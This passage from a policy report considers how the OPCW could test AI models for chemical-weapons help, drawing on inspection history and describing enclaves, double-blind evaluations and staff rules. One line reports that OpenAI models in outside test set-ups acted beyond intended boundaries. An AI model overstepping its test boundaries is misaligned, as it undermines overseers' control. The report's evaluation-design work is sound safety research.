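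The treaty's Confidentiality Annex covers how the information is handled afterwards. The Secretariat may ask only for the minimum it needs, must classify what it receives and may show it only to staff who need it for their work. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends, but these agreements didn't prevent the Douma leak. A special commission can settle disputes between a member state and the OPCW over breaches. The OPCW isn't liable if a member of staff breaks the rules, so a company that loses a trade secret can't recover its losses from the organisation.

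Samples get further protection. Inspectors should analyse them on site where possible, and their instruments can run in a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. If a sample has to leave, at least two designated laboratories analyse it, and the host can keep a portion for its own tests. To earn and keep its designation, a laboratory must pass proficiency tests in which the OPCW sends it samples whose contents the organisers know. It has a short time to identify the relevant chemicals, and it fails if it reports one that wasn't there.

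These checks protect against error better than against distortion. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said publicly that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had confidentially reported finding a chemical associated with Western armies in samples from the Skripal poisoning. The OPCW explained that the chemical came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's work. Lavrov had used a routine quality check to argue against the result. The OPCW could rebut him within days because it knew exactly what it had put in the sample.

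The United States accepted all this, but its law implementing the treaty forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. A similar condition for AI would let foreign inspectors query an American model but not take a copy out of the country.

Managed access would protect a developer's commercial secrets fairly well. Testers can question a model without learning how the company trained it, just as inspectors can take a sample without seeing the control panel. It works less well for information hazards. In a chemical plant, the company's secret is usually separate from the inspectors' evidence, so the company can cover the secret and still show the evidence. In a test of an unrestricted model, a dangerous answer is itself the evidence, and somebody has to read it to judge whether it is correct.

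### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons even though international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a much more intrusive body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), through Resolution 687 of April 1991. UNSCOM's task was to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A further resolution that August demanded that Iraq give inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle they wanted to see.

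UNSCOM had these rights on paper but needed governments' help to use them. Member states lent and paid most of its inspectors. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane, and several countries passed on intelligence about where to look. The commission needed this help because Iraq hid a great deal, and denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. Iraqi intelligence also spied on the commission, trying to learn in advance which sites the inspectors would visit.

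From the mid-1990s, UNSCOM teams listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials moved and hid material. They needed American help to decode much of it. The same signals could also reveal how Saddam Hussein's security forces worked, which interested the US government because it wanted to overthrow him. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US agencies had used the operation for their own purposes. American officials maintained that their help served the inspections. In March, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system for three years without telling the commission.

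Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the revelations forced many people who had dismissed this as propaganda to take it seriously. UNSCOM had already withdrawn its staff in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, but the reports made its return much harder to defend. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, almost four years after the last UNSCOM inspectors had left.

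UNSCOM was nonetheless effective at its main task. It supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and American investigators found no remaining stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The misuse of its inspections was damaging partly because many governments had stopped believing that the inspections had worked.

UNSCOM's use of borrowed staff is the detail most relevant to the OPCW. A testing team of specialists on loan from national laboratories would be cheaper and perhaps more expert than a permanent one, but its members would return to governments with their own uses for the results. An intelligence service could want the developer's commercial secrets, the model's predictions about chemistry or a record of what the OPCW's chemists asked. The developer could also see the chemists' questions if it hosted the model.

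The two cases differ in consent. Iraq had to accept UNSCOM as a condition of the ceasefire, and faced sanctions and air strikes when it obstructed the inspectors. A developer that gave testers access voluntarily could end the programme the same day it discovered spying. Spying would also be harder to detect. The Americans needed equipment inside Iraq to intercept signals there, whereas a tester who wanted to help a government could remember or copy a model's answer during ordinary work.

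### Checking plutonium without seeing it

The Trilateral Initiative tried to let inspectors verify plutonium from dismantled Russian and American nuclear weapons without learning classified details about it. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the initiative in September 1996. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997) describes its purpose as applying IAEA verification to such material. The two governments would place the plutonium under permanent monitoring so that neither could put it back into weapons.

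The shape and composition of the material could reveal how the warheads worked, so under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the two governments couldn't show these details to the IAEA's multinational staff. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) mentions the option of delaying inspections until each country had processed the material into a form that revealed nothing. But that would have left the most sensitive stage unmonitored.

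Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, explains that the parties first looked for an instrument that was incapable of picking up any secrets. They found none, and instead put sensitive instruments behind an information barrier, a system that keeps the measurements hidden and shows only whether the object meets an agreed criterion. It was to work as follows:

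1. The parties agree on criteria that aren't secret. The container must hold plutonium. The plutonium must have at least ten times as much of the isotope plutonium-239 as of plutonium-240, which is typical of Russian and American weapons. The mass must be above a minimum set for each facility.
2. The host puts a sealed container into the measuring system. Inspectors check its identity tag and seal but don't look inside.
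3. Detectors record gamma rays, which show whether plutonium is present and in what mix of isotopes. Other detectors count neutrons, and the two measurements together give the mass.
4. A computer behind the barrier compares the measurements with the criteria.
5. The inspectors see "pass" or "fail" and nothing else.

If the minimum were 2 kg, for example, containers holding 3 kg and 5 kg would both pass, and the inspectors couldn't tell them apart. This protection depends on keeping the minimum fixed. If inspectors knew that the mass was between 0 and 8 kg and could choose a new minimum for each test, they could start at 4 kg and halve the remaining range each time. After ten tests that returned only "pass" or "fail", they would know the mass to within about 8 grams.

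The working group also had to decide how many containers to check. It used an informal standard that diverting about 1% of the monitored stock could be strategically important. If a country had 1,000 containers and 10 were fakes, inspectors would have to test about 260, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the device never makes a mistake.

A successful test would have shown only that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, not that anyone had dismantled a weapon. The parties chose not to verify that the objects were warheads or parts of warheads, because that would have required more secret information.

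The device also had to satisfy both sides. The host needed proof that it contained nothing that could record or transmit secrets, while the inspectors needed proof that nobody had rigged it to show "pass" every time. If either side took the device away for a thorough examination, the other would have a reason to distrust it. The inspectors also had to calibrate it with unclassified material that might be quite unlike the secret objects. Shea's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, lists the authentication of the instruments among the unresolved issues.

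The working group nevertheless reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems somewhat generous, since the question of authentication was still open, but the system never went into routine use mainly for political reasons. President George W. Bush's administration didn't support the disarmament programme that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate plutonium agreement between the two countries in 2000 had also drawn attention away from the initiative. In a later summary, Shea said the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

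Shea's article puts the parties "on the brink" of a model agreement in November 2001, while *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference paper on the legal framework, says they had finished negotiating it by then. Neither country went on to sign an agreement to submit actual material. Scientists kept working on the technology and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. No secrets are known to have leaked through the barrier, but it was never tested by years of daily use or a determined attempt to defeat it.

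An information barrier for AI would need a criterion as clear as a plutonium ratio, and no such criterion exists for judging whether a model helps with chemical weapons. Russia and the United States also knew what was in their own containers, whereas a developer often doesn't know what its model can do in chemistry. The developer may therefore need the details of the test as much as the testers do.

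### What changes when the secret can be copied

| Case | Who held the secret | Who got access, and how | What leaked or went wrong | Main difference from an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | Two research teams and two journals | An advisory board, in confidence before publication | A dissenter's letter leaked; critics distrusted the funder's role | Reviewers could read the whole paper |
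| Chemical plants | Companies and states | OPCW inspectors, under managed access | Former inspectors broke secrecy rules; a minister misrepresented a laboratory result | The secret and the evidence are usually separate |
| Iraq | The Iraqi government | UNSCOM inspectors, under Security Council resolutions | US intelligence used the inspections to spy | Iraq couldn't legally withdraw its consent |
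| Trilateral Initiative | Russia and the United States | The IAEA, through a pass-or-fail device | No known leak, but no routine use | A clear physical criterion |

Plants and warheads are much easier to monitor than models because they stay in one place and can't be duplicated. Inspectors can in principle detect the theft of 1% of a plutonium stock by finding the shortage, but copying a model's weights leaves no shortage to find. A seal can show that someone has opened a container, but a digital fingerprint can only show that someone has changed a file, not that they have copied it.

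The chemical treaty's timetable also depends on the evidence being bulky. In a challenge inspection, the host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but not people or their private cars. Those limits are reasonable when the evidence is a production line or several tonnes of chemicals, but somebody hiding a file could delete it in seconds or carry it out on a USB stick.

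This difference matters less for the weights than for the answers. Weights are large, and running them takes powerful computers, which is why Baker suggests that AI inspectors could count and track specialised chips, as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and testers only send questions, the model stays in place, much as a chemical plant does, and the developer can cut off access after a problem.

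The answers are more like the bird flu papers, because a person can copy them in a moment, remember the important part or describe it in a letter, and no inspection would find every copy. Osterholm argued for caution in 2011 because "you can't unring a bell". The board asked for a secure way to share such information with people who needed it, but it had to vote before anyone had built one. A treaty body would face the same problem if it started testing before it had decided who could read the results.

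## Which safeguards would make such access workable?

Access is most likely to work if the OPCW chooses the questions and grades the answers while someone else keeps the model. This would draw on the knowledge of the OPCW's chemists without requiring the Secretariat to store the model's weights or a large collection of dangerous answers. Much would then depend on who runs the test and where.

### Who runs the test

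In the simplest design, OPCW staff would test the model from The Hague, sending questions to the developer's servers and following up on any worrying answers. They would learn more than they would from somebody else's summary. But they would hold the transcripts in a building that Russian intelligence has already targeted, and they would need engineers the Secretariat doesn't have.

A national institute could test the model on the OPCW's behalf. UK AISI and CAISI already have engineers and access, so few new people would see the model. The OPCW would specify which abilities to test and would receive a report, but it would see only what the institute's government released.

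The OPCW's designated laboratories, which analyse chemical samples, could grade the answers while the institute ran the model. The OPCW's advisers already want the Secretariat to consult these laboratories about AI tools for chemical analysis, so that somebody independent verifies claims about the tools' performance. The OPCW could check the laboratories' grading, as it checks their sample analysis, by mixing in answers whose correct grade it knows. If a laboratory misgraded 20% of answers, ten of these controls would expose at least one mistake about 89% of the time, provided the laboratory couldn't tell which answers were controls.

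In a joint test, OPCW chemists and an institute's engineers would work together at a secure site, and only agreed findings would leave it. The OPCW's staff would see the evidence directly, and each team could watch the other. The American and British institutes set a precedent in 2024, when they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together and compared it with three other models, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. But the two countries are close allies, unlike many of the OPCW's members.

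| Design | What the OPCW learns | What could leak | Whom the others must trust | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW tests from The Hague | Most, including full answers | Questions and answers held by the OPCW | The Secretariat's staff and computers | The developer and its government |
| National institute or laboratory tests for the OPCW | What the institute's government agrees to share | Answers held by one more team at most | The institute and its government | The developer, its government and the institute's government |
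| Joint test at a secure site | Nearly as much, but staff take only findings home | What people remember or smuggle out | Both teams, though each can watch the other | All of the above |

The joint test looks best for measuring a model before release, because the OPCW sees the evidence without having to store it. Testing by a national institute is a realistic fallback if the US government won't admit foreign staff. Testing from The Hague would suit released models and harmless questions, where a leak would do less damage.

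### Hiding the weights from testers and the questions from developers

Evaluators already query models whose weights stay on the developer's servers. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used OpenAI's interface to query the final model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI had also given outside teams secure access to early versions of GPT-5. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers requires little beyond staff time.

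Its weakness is that the developer can read the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give two reasons to prevent this. The developer could train its models on the questions, which is why UK AISI keeps its sets private. Questions about national security can also be sensitive, and a set written by OPCW chemists might reveal which kinds of misuse worry them most. Bucknall and colleagues find that proposals for outside access rarely consider the evaluator's secrets.

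A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a record of the software it is running, which outsiders can check before they send it anything. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works as follows:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. Whoever does so can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
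2. Both parties ask for the signed record and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Both travel in encrypted form.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to the agreed recipients.
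6. The enclave shuts down and erases its contents.

UK AISI staff, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried an early form of this in 2024. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a set of biology questions, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. With everyone on one call, the participants took 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it, including just over a minute to transfer the data and compute the result. Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic couldn't see the questions but could read the code that fed them to the model.

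Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot involved real secrets on both sides. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on the market, so it did not involve early access. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used questions that no model had seen before, some about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Only AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with private questions about harmful content. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest that the method would suit highly sensitive tests by government bodies. They work for Google, which sells the cloud service the pilot used, but governments do need a way to hide their questions.

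In the pilot, the protection was weaker than the design is meant to provide. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect some proprietary code that Google's model needed. An enclave should be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the chip's signed record. An OPCW test would be more convincing on a cloud that the developer doesn't own, as in the 2024 trial, which used Microsoft's.

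Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini model ran on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of chips, but the organisers of the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at the same time. The encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, so the main delays come from legal agreements and code review.

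A developer could also supply one version for the test and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would prove which model took a test and disclose only the result, but they have not been built. Even a perfect identifier could not match the OPCW's helpful-only version to the public one, because the two versions are different. Testers could put the same harmless questions to both and look for unexplained differences.

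NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, which may inform voluntary standards. But chemists still have to read the models' answers, so the OPCW would need both encryption and rules for those chemists.

### Rules for the site, the staff and the answers

An isolated site keeps the model's answers off ordinary networks. NNSA already uses one, at the Top Secret level, for its nuclear-related tests of Claude. Charnock and colleagues list cheaper measures from other industries, including supervised reading rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. An isolated site has running costs, and people who can't enter it can't examine the evidence.

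Someone must check that the test environment is actually isolated. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that test set-ups at two outside partners had let its models act beyond the intended boundaries. The company then began revising how such tests handle isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping, according to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*. Tests in which the model only gives written answers and has no access to tools avoid most of this danger.

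Vetting is harder for the OPCW than for a national agency, because no single government can check the backgrounds of an international staff. Limiting what any one person can do makes vetting less critical. Accounts can expire automatically, and an audit trail can record every action. Under a two-person rule, one tester proposes a question and another must approve it before it goes to the model. If each question takes both people ten minutes, 500 questions take about 167 working hours, compared with 83 for one person working alone. The rule doesn't help if both people are dishonest, and it can't stop anyone from remembering an answer.

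The surest protection against leaked answers is to generate fewer dangerous ones. Testers can use harmless tasks or have the model choose between options instead of writing instructions, but both methods make the test less realistic. With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, and a model that recognises a sound plan may be unable to write one.

Banning tools has a similar drawback. FedScoop reports that in the joint American and British test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below human experts on biological research questions but sometimes beat them once testers gave it specialist software. A chemistry test without tools could also understate a model's abilities.

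After grading, the OPCW could classify the scores and destroy the answers. Destroying them is cheap, but it would leave no evidence to check if somebody later disputed the grade. A compromise is to keep one encrypted copy for a year and require both the OPCW's and the national institute's keys to open it.

### Protecting the testers' independence

Encryption can remove a developer's reasons for refusing access, but the developer can still refuse. In OpenMined's projects up to early 2025, the system's owner could approve or reject every question, which is partly why Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. Their example is an American bill that would require social media companies to give information to researchers approved by the National Science Foundation. A similar law for AI could require developers to accept tests by a national institute, much as EU law already requires them to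 accept tests by the European Commission. It could also let the institute bring in OPCW staff.

A contract gives weaker protection but needs no new law. It could fix the number of days and the versions supplied, and let the developer reject a question only in writing and on security grounds. The developer could still decline to renew it. The OPCW should therefore keep the right to announce that a test didn't take place, so that refusing would expose the developer to public criticism.

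Independent funding is possible but rarely complete. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The OPCW could pay for its use of the models from a fund that has several contributors and caps each one's share. It could also assign laboratories to models by lot, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors.

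Disclosure costs almost nothing. Each tester would list shares, past employers and current job applications, and anyone with a recent tie to the developer would not grade its model. Cooling-off periods are more expensive. Paying a departing specialist who earns €150,000 half salary for a year would cost €75,000. The OPCW could reduce the cost by applying the rule only to people who had graded answers or signed a finding, and only to jobs with developers they had assessed.

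Terms on publication have improved for some evaluators. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October METR got better terms from Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks. METR may question those redactions in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo Research, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and name the questions it couldn't assess.

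Anthropic's terms are stricter in the field closest to the OPCW's work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. NDTV reports that SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish, although Anthropic will consider better terms afterwards. To avoid such a veto, the OPCW could agree with the developer in advance on the form of the finding. The developer could then object to hazardous information or trade secrets in the supporting text, but not to the grade.

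No evaluator is known to have combined all these safeguards in a chemical test.

| Safeguard | Status | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a model on the developer's servers | In use by METR, UK AISI and others | The developer can read the questions |
| Classified or isolated site | In use for NNSA's nuclear tests | Expensive, and few people see the evidence |
| Enclave that hides questions and weights | Tried in 2024 and 2026 | Unproven for the largest models |
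| Expiring accounts, audit trails and divided duties | In use in other industries | Staff time |
| Access guaranteed by law | In force for the European Commission | No treaty body has it |
| No payment from the developer | In use by METR | Still relies on the developer for access |
| Right to publish, with limited redactions | In use since late 2026 for METR and Apollo | Terms vary between evaluators |
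| Chips that prove which model took the test | On paper | Needs new hardware |
| Second panel that re-grades sealed answers | On paper for chemical tests of AI | More people read the answers |
| Graded finding for treaty members | On paper | Members can't see the evidence |

### An imagined evaluation

Suppose a developer claims that its next model, even without safeguards, would be little better than free tools at answering questions about known chemical weapons. The OPCW asks to check the claim under a contract that allows 20 business days. The developer's government has a week to object and doesn't. The model runs in an enclave on another company's cloud, and the testers work in a closed room at a national institute. If enclaves can't yet handle a model this large, it has to run on the developer's servers, where the developer could read the questions.

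Before the test, six chemists from the OPCW and two designated laboratories write 200 questions. Most concern harmless chemicals that pose similar problems, and the rest concern weapons whose chemistry the panel already knows. The institute records a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. The developer learns the number of questions and their subjects but doesn't see the text.

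The panel also sets the grades in advance. A lead of less than 10 percentage points over the free tools counts as little or no added help, 10 to 25 points as some, and more than 25 as serious. A fourth grade, "undetermined", is for failed tests.

An engineer from the institute loads the file. The enclave runs every question through the helpful-only version with its filters off, the version meant for the public, and a free open-weight model with open chemistry software. This produces 600 answers, and the OPCW adds 20 controls. Two chemists from different countries grade each answer without knowing which model wrote it. At ten minutes an answer, grading takes each of the six chemists about 34 hours.

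The free tools answer 80 of the 200 questions correctly (40%), the helpful-only version 150 (75%) and the public version 10 (5%). The helpful-only version leads the free tools by 35 points. With 200 questions, chance could shift that lead by about nine points either way, so the true lead is probably above 25 points and the grade is "serious". The developer's claim was wrong. The public version is graded "little or no added help" because its safeguards blocked most of the questions.

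Two vetted employees of the developer come to the site to read the worst answers, so the company can fix the problem. This reveals some of the questions, which the OPCW then retires. The developer and its government decide whether to delay the release.

On release day, the member states receive the two grades, the identifiers of the versions tested and a list of what the panel didn't examine. The list includes determined attempts to get round the safeguards and trials with human participants, so the grades describe the quality of the answers, not what a beginner could do with them. The states don't receive scores by topic, because those could help a weapons maker. Employing six chemists for 20 days would cost about €80,000 at salaries of €150,000 a year, excluding travel, computing and the site.

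### Where the safeguards conflict

Secrecy protects the answers but also prevents member states from checking the grade. Anthropic similarly says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outside evaluators examine the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. This works only if readers trust the evaluators.

If a member state disputed the finding in the imagined test, three new chemists, drawn by lot from an approved list, could re-grade 60 of the helpful-only version's 200 answers, chosen at random from the sealed copy. If the first panel had misgraded ten of the 200, the sample would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. Re-grading would probably catch careless or biased grading, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that distrusted everyone on the list, and each repeat would let more people read the answers.

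Tight limits also make the test less like real misuse. A fixed list of questions stops testers from pursuing their own interests, but someone misusing the model would ask follow-up questions and might get much further. The panel could use only the fixed list for weapons chemistry, and test harmless tasks both with and without follow-up questions. The difference in results on the harmless tasks would give a rough idea of how far the fixed list understates the danger.

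The developer's logs are the hardest problem. A developer that reads every request can catch a tester who misuses the model, and after the unauthorised use of Mythos it has good reason to want this. But it would also see the OPCW's questions. An enclave would hide those questions from the developer, but the developer then could not tell whether a tester was doing the job or seeking help with a weapon.

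The fixed list helps because the enclave can reject any question that two people haven't approved. The full log could stay with the sealed answers, while the developer received only the number of requests and an alert if somebody tried to ask a question that wasn't on the list. A second person would have to watch the open conversations, so the developer would be relying on the OPCW and the institute to supervise their own staff.

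Developers may accept that more readily after a low-risk trial. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they extended inspections to long-range ones. The OPCW could begin with a released model and harmless questions, then move to a helpful-only version once the participants had learned which rules were impractical.
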